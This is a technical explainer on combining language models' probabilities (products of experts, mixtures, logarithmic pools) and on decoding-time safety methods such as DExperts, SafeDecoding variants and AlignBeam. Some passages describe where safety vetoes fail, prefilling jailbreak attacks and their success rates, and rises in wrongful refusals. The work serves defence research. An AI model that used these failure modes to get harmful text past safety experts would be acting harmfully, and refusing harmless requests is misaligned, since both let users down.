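The plain product avoids dilution because every exponent is one, so adding an indifferent expert does not change the result. Adding experts that favour harm does change it, and each one keeps its full weight however many there are.

Suppose that seven experts each favour harm by nine to one, and an eighth gives it $10^{-6}$. Multiplying the odds gives

$$10^{-6}\times 9^{7}\approx 4.8,$$

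which is a probability of about 83%. With five experts in favour of harm the figure would be 6%, and with six it would be 35%. More confident experts need fewer votes. Three that favour harm by 99 to one are enough to bring it to 49%.

In a plain product, no weight weakens the veto, and the limit is $\varepsilon/Z$ because multiplying the vetoing expert's probabilities by numbers no greater than one can't increase their total. But $Z$ is now the sum of products of eight probabilities, about $5.8\times10^{-7}$ here. That is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the limit is above one and rules nothing out.

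The other rules give very different results for the same eight experts:

| Rule | Pooled probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Plain product | 83% |
| Mixture | 79% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 55% |
| Rescaled minimum | 0.001% |

The plain product gives harm a higher probability than the mixture does, even though the mixture has no veto. The minimum gives harm a far lower probability because it uses only the lowest value for each outcome. Those values are $10^{-6}$ for harm and 0.1 for safety, no matter how many experts report nine to one for harm.

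The plain product's answer of 83% is correct if the experts are forecasting, start from even odds and have independent evidence, because seven moderately strong pieces of evidence then outweigh one very strong piece. If the seven all rely on the same evidence, it should count only once, and the correct probability of harm is about 0.0009%. When the experts are instead choosing a system's outputs, the same multiplication means seven copies of one permissive model can outweigh a cautious one.

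### No acceptable alternative

The rescaled minimum resists both dilution and outvoting, but it fails when another expert vetoes safety more strongly than the first vetoes harm. Suppose expert A gives harm a probability of $10^{-6}$, as before, and expert B gives safety a probability of only $10^{-9}$.

| Rule | Harm, before rescaling | Safety, before rescaling | Pooled probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
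| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | $10^{-3}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | 97% |
| Rescaled minimum | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 99.9% |
| Plain product | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 99.9% |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the logarithmic pool, A has the same weight and gives harm the same probability as in the two-expert case where harm came out at 0.1%, but $Z$ has fallen from 0.71 to about 0.001. Weighting reduces A's penalty from 13.8 to 6.91, and $\log(1/Z)$ cancels 6.88 of that. Before rescaling, the veto works as intended, and harm has a value of only one in a thousand. But the value for safety is about thirty times smaller still, so when the values are rescaled to sum to one, harm gets most of the probability.

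The minimum does no better because it has a $Z$ of its own. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, show that for two experts this $Z$ equals one minus their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. They prove that the rescaled minimum gives a set of outcomes at most $\varepsilon/Z$, and use this to limit how often a model reproduces copyrighted text. The minimum has no exponent to dilute the veto, but it is never larger than a geometric mean, so its $Z$ is never larger either. In this example $Z$ is about one in a million, which is almost exactly A's probability for harm, and the limit $\varepsilon/Z$ comes to 99.9%.

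B favours harm in this example, but the same thing can happen when neither expert does. Suppose there are two safe answers and each expert accepts only one of them, as might happen if two language models used different standard wording for a refusal.

| | Harm | Safe answer 1 | Safe answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.001 | 0.999 | $10^{-9}$ |
| Expert B | 0.001 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.999 |
| Mixture | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
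| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both experts give harm a probability of 0.1%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 94%, and the plain product and the minimum each give it more than 99%. This happens because every other outcome gets a much lower probability than 0.1% from at least one expert. A mixture can't make this error, because its probability for any set of outcomes is an average of the experts' probabilities and so never exceeds the highest of them.

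This failure is easy to miss if someone first sorts the outcomes into "harmful" and "safe". The two experts then look identical, $Z$ appears to be one, and the pool appears to leave harm at 0.1%, but the actual $Z$ is about 0.001. Balsubramani gives the general rule that merging outcomes can raise $Z$ or leave it unchanged but never lower it. Measuring overlap with broad categories can therefore make the veto look safer than it is.

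### A ranking with no ceiling

The probabilities that a logarithmic pool gives to any two outcomes $x$ and $y$ are in the ratio

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}=\prod_k\left(\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(y)}\right)^{w_k}.$$

$Z$ and the absolute size of each expert's probabilities have cancelled out, so an expert influences the ratio only by giving one outcome more probability than the other. For instance, an expert that spreads its probability evenly over a million possible outputs gives each harmful output a probability of one in a million, but it doesn't veto any of them, because every safe output gets the same probability.

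So a soft veto makes an outcome less likely relative to the alternatives but does not cap its probability. If A lowered its probability for harm from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ in the two-outcome example, the logarithmic pool would give harm about 3% instead of 97%. If B then lowered its probability for safety from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-15}$, harm would return to 97%. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, a low enough probability for safety from B makes harm almost certain. A cap requires an additional condition, such as having the system abstain when $Z$ falls below a minimum value.

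### Why a softmax never produces a zero

An exact zero would survive all of these cases as long as some other outcome kept a value above zero. Language models don't supply one, because they usually end in a softmax. If token $v$ has the score $s_v$, the softmax gives it the probability

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(s_v/\tau)}{\sum_u\exp(s_u/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau > 0$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token's probability is positive.

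*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same fact from what the softmax optimises. The softmax outputs the distribution that maximises expected score plus $\tau$ times entropy. Moving a little probability to a token with a bad score lowers the expected score at a fixed rate, but it raises the entropy at a rate that grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. Close enough to zero, the entropy gain is always larger than the loss in score.

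How low can a softmax probability go? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if there are $n$ scores and the highest exceeds the lowest by $\delta$, then

$$p(v)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

They use the result to study attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its input, but it holds for any softmax. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a spread of 20 and a temperature of one, no token's probability can be below about $2\times10^{-14}$. Raising the temperature to two lifts this floor to about $5\times10^{-10}$. In the diluted pool of ten, a vetoing expert needed a probability of $10^{-30}$, which would require a spread of at least 58 at a temperature of one. A whole text can be much less probable than any single token, because the model multiplies the probabilities of all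 its tokens, but the product is still above zero.

Pooling such models doesn't produce a zero either. Lee and colleagues point out that adding models' scores before a softmax corresponds exactly to logarithmic pooling. The pool is therefore another softmax, applied to the weighted average of the models' scores, and it has its own floor above zero.

Training also discourages very low probabilities. The loss on each word of the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that models therefore give a little probability to every word. They describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part had a weight of 0.2 and the vocabulary contained 50,000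 words, each word that should be impossible would get a probability of about four in a million, but together such words could get up to a fifth of the total. The description is an idealisation, but it suggests that each expert in a product may itself behave like a mixture and so be unable to exclude any word.

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but does not eliminate them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that safety-trained models gave harmful answers to many requests with low probability, often so low that the answers appeared only after thousands of attempts.

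Computer arithmetic can produce an exact zero by accident. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exponential rounds to zero when its exponent falls below about −103 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, or about −92 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. The paper found such zeros in the attention weights of models that penalise distant words. Software usually subtracts the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, so a token's probability would round to zero only if its score were roughly 100 below the highest. Multiplying experts' probabilities directly makes accidental zeros more likely. If eight experts each give an outcome a probability of one in a million, the product is $10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero although no expert excluded the outcome. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities instead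 avoids this.

Zeros produced by rounding depend on the number format, not on whether an output is harmful. A deliberate hard veto has to come from a separate step, such as the cut-offs that many text generators apply after the softmax.

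## How is multiplication used to steer the text a language model writes?

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A developer can steer the writing without retraining the model by multiplying each probability by a number that is low for unwanted tokens, then rescaling the results to sum to one before the draw.

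That number can come from a classifier, which estimates whether the text will have some attribute, such as politeness. It can also come from two extra language models, one trained on wanted text and one on unwanted text. Both designs produce a soft veto, and both now also rely on cut-offs that set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero.

### Multiplying by a classifier

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, derive the classifier design from Bayes' rule. Write $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, $x_t$ for a candidate next token and $a$ for the attribute. Then

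$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P(a\mid x_{<t},x_t).$$

The first factor comes from the base model, which the developer wants to steer. The second is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if $x_t$ comes next. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein take every prefix of each example text and label it by whether the complete text has the attribute.

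Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbour is", the attribute is politeness, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next.

| Next token | Base model | Classifier | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kind" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 71.2% |
| "odd" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 28.5% |
| an insult | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.3% |

The classifier's low value cuts the insult's probability from 20% to 0.3%. The products sum to 0.632, which is the normalising constant $Z$. If the classifier is accurate, this is the chance that the base model would finish the text politely without any steering. A very low $Z$ would mean that the base model was already likely to finish the text rudely, but the last column would not show this, because rescaling always makes it sum to 100%.

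FUDGE can combine several classifiers by multiplying their outputs into the base model's probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are roughly independent. Yang and Klein tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of a couplet, the model had to write a second line that was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained a separate classifier for each requirement. The base model, GPT-2 Medium, never met all three requirements unaided. A version fine-tuned for the task met them 21% of the time, and FUDGE met them 44%.

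Even with three soft vetoes, more than half the lines broke at least one rule. Yang and Klein point out that a program could succeed every time by rejecting any word that breaks the metre or rhyme. That hard veto is possible only when a program can check the rule word by word, which it cannot do for an attribute such as topic or formality. They also state that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute. The classifier is only approximate, and to save computation, FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 most likely tokens at each step.

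An ordinary classifier has to process every candidate token separately, which is slow with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by building the classifier out of a language model. They train the model on text with a label at the start, such as "positive" or "negative". Running it once with each label gives the probability of every possible next token under both. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives

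$$P(a\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{P(x_{\le t}\mid a)}{P(x_{\le t}\mid a)+P(x_{\le t}\mid \bar a)},$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the text including the candidate token and $\bar a$ is the opposite label. (GeDi also adjusts for the length of the text.) Two runs of the small model therefore score the whole vocabulary. In Krause and colleagues' test, guiding GPT-2 XL this way raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

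GeDi strengthens the soft veto by raising the classifier's probability to a power $\omega$ greater than one before multiplying. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later tested GeDi against its own method, using the recommended power of 30. At that power, a token to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 is multiplied by a factor about 34 times smaller than a token at 0.9.

GeDi then adds a hard veto based on the classifier. It ranks the tokens by the classifier's probability and keeps them from the top down until they hold a set share of the weighted distribution. It also keeps every token whose classifier probability is above a threshold, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the share was 20% and the threshold was 0.8. Because the filter always keeps that 20%, it cannot reject every token, however low the classifier scores them.

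### Dividing by an anti-expert

DExperts replaces the classifier with two language models. The expert has been trained on wanted text and the anti-expert on unwanted text. The method multiplies the base model's probability $P$ by the expert's probability $P^+$ and divides by the anti-expert's probability $P^-$:

$$\tilde P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

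The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the two extra models can shift the base model's probabilities. In practice the program adds and subtracts the models' scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to multiplying and dividing their probabilities and then renormalizing.

Dividing by the anti-expert cancels most of the preferences it shares with the expert, leaving mainly the difference between toxic and non-toxic text. Liu and colleagues trained both models on website comments, so both favour the vocabulary and style of comments. Multiplying by the expert alone would therefore push the base model towards writing comments. GeDi gets the same benefit from comparing two labels.

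Here is the neighbour example again with $\alpha=2$, the strength that Liu and colleagues used for toxicity.

| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio squared | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kind" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 2.000 | 82.9% |
| "odd" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.36 | 0.408 | 16.9% |
| an insult | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.1% |

The insult's final probability is far below the expert's 5%, because the anti-expert assigns the insult eight times the probability that the expert does, and the method squares that ratio.

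### The 2021 test and its replication

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated every continuation, and they counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger language model.

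| System | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.41 |

With the large experts, the chance of a toxic continuation fell by three quarters, and the text became moderately less fluent. The non-toxic expert on its own was not much safer than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the anti-expert. The expert still helped, since the output was more toxic and less fluent when Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model.

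Small experts reduced toxicity as effectively as large ones, and training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi's results.

Human raters saw a smaller difference in toxicity when they compared single continuations from DExperts and GPT-2. They judged the two equally fluent and rated DExperts less toxic only 10% more often than the reverse. This is less surprising given that most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless, whereas the automatic test used the most toxic of 25.

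Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues released. They also used an old model, GPT-2 Small, which is smaller than the base model in the 2021 test. They lowered $\alpha$ to 1.5, added a penalty for repetition and generated one continuation per prompt. The share of continuations that scored below the toxicity threshold rose from 95.8% without steering to 100% with DExperts.

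A perfect score on one continuation per prompt is a weaker result than a perfect score on 25. If each continuation had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be about 66%. The two studies' figures therefore can't be compared directly.

Surana and colleagues then tried prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements that avoid slurs and rely on stereotypes or coded language, and 98.5% of the continuations scored as safe. They attribute the drop to the anti-expert's training data, which was mostly openly toxic comments. The size of the drop is uncertain because they did not report how GPT-2 scores on these prompts without steering, and they allowed 30 tokens instead of 20. The true rate of implicit hate may also be higher than 1.5% because Perspective API detects it poorly, as they acknowledge.

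Steering raised the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Much of this tenfold increase probably comes from the implementation, because running three models of similar size should roughly triple the time, and Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of between two and four times. On ToxiGen the time rose again, to 3.2 seconds. The continuations there were longer, which would account for most of the increase, since DExperts does the same calculation for every token. Surana and colleagues instead interpret the increase as the method needing more computation for difficult prompts.

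### Why division is not a veto

In a product of ordinary experts, no expert can directly cancel another's penalty, because energies are never negative. Division breaks this rule. Under DExperts, a token's total energy is

$$E+\alpha E^{+}-\alpha E^{-},$$

and the last term is a reward that grows without limit as the anti-expert's probability approaches zero.

Suppose the vocabulary in the neighbour example also contains a meaningless token. The base model and the expert both give it a probability of one in 100,000, and the anti-expert gives it one in 100 million. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is 1,000. Squaring that ratio and multiplying by the base model's probability gives 10. The products for the other three tokens sum to 2.4, so the meaningless token's final probability is 81%. Its probability rises this much because it is even less likely in toxic text than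 in ordinary text.

In practice, too, subtracting log-probabilities can give a high score to a token that makes no sense in its context. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracts a weak model's log-probabilities from a strong model's, gives the example of "Net-Message". *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts one model's outputs under a good and a bad instruction, warns that subtraction can inflate the score of any token that is extremely unlikely under the bad one. The warning also applies to DExperts because the formulas are so similar. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that its version of contrastive decoding is the DExperts formula with one model serving as both base and expert.

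The anti-expert also cannot veto the tokens it gives high probability. The highest probability it can give an insult is one, and dividing by one leaves the insult's value unchanged. The insult becomes less likely only because dividing by smaller probabilities raises the values of other tokens.

DExperts removes the meaningless token before bringing in the expert and anti-expert. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the base model's probability. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into probabilities of exactly zero. Liu and colleagues write that the other two models then cannot reintroduce a token from outside the set. In the example, "kind", "odd" and the insult remain, and their final probabilities are the same as before.

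*Contrastive Decoding* uses a relative cut-off. It keeps a token $v$ only if

$$P(v)\ge\lambda\max_u P(u),$$

where $P$ is the stronger model's distribution and $\lambda$ is 0.1. This also protects obvious choices. When one token is plainly correct, both models give it a high probability and subtraction cancels its lead, but the cut-off often removes every competitor. The method remains in use: *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes the same cut-off, again with minus infinity for every excluded token.

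These cut-offs are hard vetoes, but they come from the base model, not the safety expert. They exclude tokens that are implausible in context, harmful or not. The insult passes the cut-off because the base model gives it a probability of 20%, and only the soft veto lowers its probability.

### The base model can veto a refusal

A base model's veto becomes dangerous when the model would almost never give the safe response. Suppose someone makes a harmful request that the base model is likely to comply with. A safety expert would refuse, starting with the token "I", as in "I can't help with that".

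| Next token | Base model | Safety expert | Plain product | Product after a 90% cut-off by the base | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.930 | 0.01 | 85% | 100% | 47% |
| "Here" | 0.069 | 0.01 | 6% | 0 | 4% |
| "I" | 0.001 | 0.98 | 9% | 0 | 49% |

The expert gives the refusal a probability of 98%, but the plain product reduces it to 9%. The cut-off removes the refusal, since "Sure" alone has more than 90% of the base model's probability. The expert's soft veto on "Sure" has no effect, because no other token is left.

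The mixture does much better here because the expert needs to add an option, the refusal, and a veto can only remove options. When the expert has a weight of one half, the refusal's probability is at least 49%, whatever the base model's probabilities are. This reverses the usual argument for multiplication and helps explain why recent safety methods that combine two models at each token often don't multiply them. Three such methods, from 2025 and 2026, differ in how much of the base model's veto they keep. Their main tests used open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

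#### Keeping the base model's veto but checking the expert

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGATE*, work on preventing security flaws in AI-written code. They build on an earlier method, CoSec+, in which a small security expert proposes each token. If $S$ is the expert's probability for the proposed token and $B$ is the base model's, CoSec+ accepts the token when

$$\frac{B}{S}>0.3.$$

Otherwise it draws a token from the base model instead.

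The test lets the base model block the expert's tokens, most easily when the expert gives them high probability. If the expert gives a secure function 0.90 and the base model gives it 0.20, the ratio is 0.22 and the token fails. If the expert spreads its probability almost evenly over many tokens and gives one of them 0.01, a base probability of 0.004 is enough for that token to pass. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed base probability, lowering the expert's probability can only make acceptance easier. The expert can therefore add random tokens when the code is unfamiliar.

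CoGATE adds a check on the expert's confidence. It measures confidence either by the expert's highest probability for any token or by entropy, which reflects how concentrated the whole distribution is. When confidence falls below a threshold, the method ignores the expert and draws that token from the base model.

The main test was CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check whether it is correct and secure. With ten attempts per task, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 41.0% alone, 44.2% with CoSec+ and 56.8% with CoGATE's entropy check. With one attempt, CoGATE raised the score from 13.6% to 19.8%, so most programs still failed. Gains on the other models were smaller.

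The check can also exclude an expert that is right. On a separate test of security alone, StarCoder-1B's share of secure programs fell from 56.4% under CoSec+ to 37.7% under the entropy version, which is lower than with no expert. CoGATE also keeps the ratio test, so the base model can still block a confident expert's secure function, as in the example with 0.90 and 0.20.

#### Suspending the veto when the models disagree

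Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, start from an earlier defence called SafeDecoding, which allows only tokens that rank highly for both the base model and a safety expert. Either model can therefore block good tokens from the other. Wang and colleagues point out that this can exclude safety tokens to which the base model gives low probability, as well as useful tokens that a small expert ranks too low, which makes the combined model less capable.

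The method normally uses the intersection, which admits only tokens that are among the top tokens of both models. If none of the base model's first few choices are in the intersection, it falls back on the base model's own top tokens. When a request looks harmful, it switches to the union, which admits the top tokens of either model. It detects such requests by having the small expert draft several tokens ahead and measuring how many the combined model accepts. The two models' predictions tend to match on ordinary requests and differ on harmful ones, so a low acceptance rate triggers the union.

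Within the permitted set, the method scores each token by

$$P_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(P_{\text{expert}}-P_{\text{base}}).$$

For $\alpha$ between zero and one, this is a mixture that gives the expert weight $\alpha$. For the Llama 2 models, the weight was 0.3 under the intersection and 0.8 under the union. In the refusal example, a weight of 0.8 would give "I" a score of about 0.78.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence against attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Their expert was a small model trained to recover and refuse even after such an opening. The attack succeeded 47–50% of the time against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B and 3–6% with the defence, depending on the length of the opening. The defence lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81.8% to 75.2%. Fine-tuning the large model directly reduced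 the attack's success rate further, to 1–2%, but lowered the GSM8K score to 10.3%.

SafeDecoding barely reduced the success of these attacks on the older Llama 2 7B. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of the union, because SafeDecoding's expert had not learned to recover from a harmful opening. A different attack on another model, Vicuna, succeeded 4% of the time against SafeDecoding and 18% of the time against the newer method. With the newer method, Llama 2 7B's rate of wrongful refusals on a test of sensitive but legitimate questions rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%.

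It also made the models faster, because the large model can check several drafted tokens at once. Llama 2 13B took 29% less time per token with the defense than without it.

#### Averaging the opening tokens

AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes the base model's veto at the start of every answer by averaging the base model's probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model called the anchor, usually with equal weights. The two models can have different vocabularies, because AlignBeam converts the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to text and then into the base model's tokens.

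AlignBeam takes the three most likely first tokens of the averaged distribution and extends each into a separate answer. In the refusal example, it would keep "I", "Sure" and "Here" as openings, even though the base model gives "I" a probability of only one in a thousand. The averaging usually covers the first six tokens, and the base model then finishes each answer alone. The small anchor model rates the three answers for harm, and AlignBeam returns the safest.

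Chawla and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter anchor on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including medical, financial and mathematical models. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a fixed list of phrases, such as "I cannot".

| Test | Average refusal rate before | With AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| HarmBench, standard set (harmful requests) | 25.9% | 76.4% |
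| WildJailbreak (requests that disguise the harm) | 19.5% | 21.0% |

Part of the gain comes from generating several answers and choosing among them, not from averaging. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with a version that had no safety training, this step still produced much of the improvement on Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training in the anchor added about 25 percentage points.

Removing the veto also lets the anchor's mistakes affect the output. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Changing the anchor's weight hardly affected wrongful refusals on another set of harmless requests, so Chawla and colleagues conclude that the limit is how accurately the anchor judges requests. Accuracy on mathematical and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points, though they measured this in a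 mode that uses less compute and generates a single answer.

Chawla and colleagues think results on WildJailbreak barely improved for a different reason. The anchor influences only the opening tokens, so it can do little about harm that appears later in an answer. The mathematical model showed the same weakness on plainer requests. With six averaged tokens, it began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so they had to extend the averaging to 20 tokens.

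## Does the veto hold when text is produced one token at a time?

Steering methods such as DExperts combine the models' probabilities one token at a time, rescaling them at each step. This gives a different distribution from multiplying the models' probabilities for whole texts, and harm is usually a property of a whole text. The token-by-token method can give a text a probability of one quarter even when one of the models gives it a probability near zero.

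### Rescaling once or at every token

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the two versions the global and the local product of experts. The global, or whole-text, product multiplies the experts' probabilities for a complete text $x$ and rescales once:

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_k(x)$$

The local, or token-level, product rescales at each position $t$:

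$$Q(x)=\prod_t\frac{\prod_k p_k(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_v\prod_k p_k(v\mid x_{<t})$$

An expert's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the numerators of the two formulas are equal. Only the divisors differ. $Z$ is the same for every text, but $Z_t$ depends on what the text says so far, which gives

$$P(x)\;\propto\;Q(x)\prod_t Z_t.$$

Like $Z$, $Z_t$ is the probability that independent draws from the experts match, but for a single token. It is small where the experts conflict, and dividing by it leaves a distribution that no longer shows the conflict.

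Suppose two experts, each with an exponent of one, both give the first token a 0.5 probability of being A and 0.5 of being B. After B, only one ending is possible. After A, the first expert gives the ending x a probability of 0.99 and the ending y 0.01, and the second gives x 0.01 and y 0.99.

| Text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Mixture | Token-level product | Whole-text product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
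| Ax | 0.495 | 0.005 | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| Ay | 0.005 | 0.495 | 25% | 25% | 1% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 98% |

In the token-level product, A and B tie at the first token, so each gets 50%. After A, x and y also tie, with products of 0.0099 each. Those products sum to only 0.0198, while the products after B sum to one. Rescaling at each token removes this difference by making both sums one. The whole-text product keeps it, so texts starting with B are together about fifty times as likely as texts starting with A.

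If x is harmful and the second expert is the safety expert, the token-level product produces the harmful text 25% of the time, although the safety expert gives it a probability of 0.5%. The mixture gives exactly the same result in this example, so multiplying has achieved nothing. The limit of $\varepsilon/Z$ on a plain product, about 2% here, applies only when the experts' probabilities for whole texts are multiplied.

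A hard veto does carry over, because a zero for any token makes the text's probability zero under both products. But it may come after the earlier tokens have left no good alternative. If the second expert gave x a probability of zero and y a probability of one, the token-level product would never write Ax, but it would write Ay half the time, even though the first expert gives Ay only 0.5%.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with a rule against words of more than five letters. The program blocked every token that would break the rule and asked a model to continue "The Fed says". The model reached dead ends such as "a 30-yr fixed mortg", because the rule allows the five letters of "mortg" but not the rest of the word.

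$Z_t$ can also be small when the experts agree, if the next token is hard to predict. Multiplying a model by itself squares its probabilities, and *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens. The model starts with *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40% of the time. After *a* it writes another *a* with probability 0.9, and after *b* either token is equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives those that begin with *b* 21.3% of the total, while squaring and rescaling at each token gives them 30.8%. The difference arises because two copies of the model are less likely to draw the same next token after *b* than after *a*. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes squaring whole-text probabilities as favoring openings with few but likely continuations.

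A whole-text plain product therefore also penalises an opening that can continue in many acceptable ways. The logarithmic pool avoids this because its $Z_t$ is one when the experts are identical, but its correction is weaker. In the example with A and B, a whole-text logarithmic pool with equal weights gives Ax and Ay about 8% each, and B 83%.

### Why most methods work token by token

To draw the next token correctly from the whole-text product, a program needs one more factor:

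$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;F(x_{\le t})\prod_k p_k(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $F$ is the sum of the experts' multiplied probabilities over every possible way of finishing the text. It is 0.0198 after A and 1 after B. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms. The token-level product leaves out $F$, so for each token it needs only a sum over the vocabulary and one run of each model.

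FUDGE's classifier, which predicts whether the finished text will have an attribute, is meant to estimate such a factor. Loula and colleagues note that generating text token by token is exact if the prediction is exact. The whole-text mixture needs no prediction, because one randomly chosen expert can generate the entire text.

Chan and colleagues measured how much the token-level and whole-text products can differ in a small test with GPT-2. They used two prompts as the experts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and collected 200 completions with a search guided by the token-level product. They scored each completion under both products and compared the scores with its probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with these probabilities at 0.958, while the token-level scores correlated at 0.090, which is too weak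 to distinguish from zero.

The token-level product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". A word like "a" is a likely start after either prompt, and the token-level product does not reduce its probability when the rest of the completion is unlikely. This result comes from one pair of prompts and an old model, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

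### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the whole-text product by writing many candidate texts side by side. All candidates start empty with equal weights, and the program repeats three steps until every candidate is finished:

1. It extends each candidate by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
2. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the $Z_t$ that the token-level product divided out.
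3. It draws a new set of candidates from the current ones, with chances proportional to their weights, and makes the weights equal again. Candidates with high weights get copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

At the end, the program picks one finished text with probability proportional to its weight. Lew and colleagues call the weights a form of "hindsight" because they lower an opening's chances once its continuations turn out badly.

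With 100 candidates in the example, about 50 start with A and 50 with B. Their weights are equal after the first step. At the second step, the A candidates' weights fall to 0.0198 times their previous value, while the B candidates' weights do not change. The A candidates then hold 2% of the total weight, so about 98 of the 100 new candidates start with B, which matches the whole-text product.

In practice programs resample only when the weights have become uneven. They track an effective number of candidates,

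$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the actual number when the weights are equal. It falls from 100 to 52 in the example. Chan and colleagues resample when it drops below 90% of the actual number.

Resampling early matters because small mismatches accumulate. If a program applied the weights only at the end, the number of candidates it needed would grow exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the whole-text and token-level products. One fork like the choice between A and B adds about 0.6, so twenty independent forks in one text would add 12 and require roughly 150,000 candidates.

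The method matches the whole-text product exactly only as the number of candidates grows without limit. With few candidates, a good opening may never appear. In the earlier refusal example, the plain product gave the token that starts a refusal a 9% chance, so with ten candidates, about two runs in five would contain no refusal to copy. If the base model's cut-off had set that token's probability to zero, adding candidates would not bring it back.

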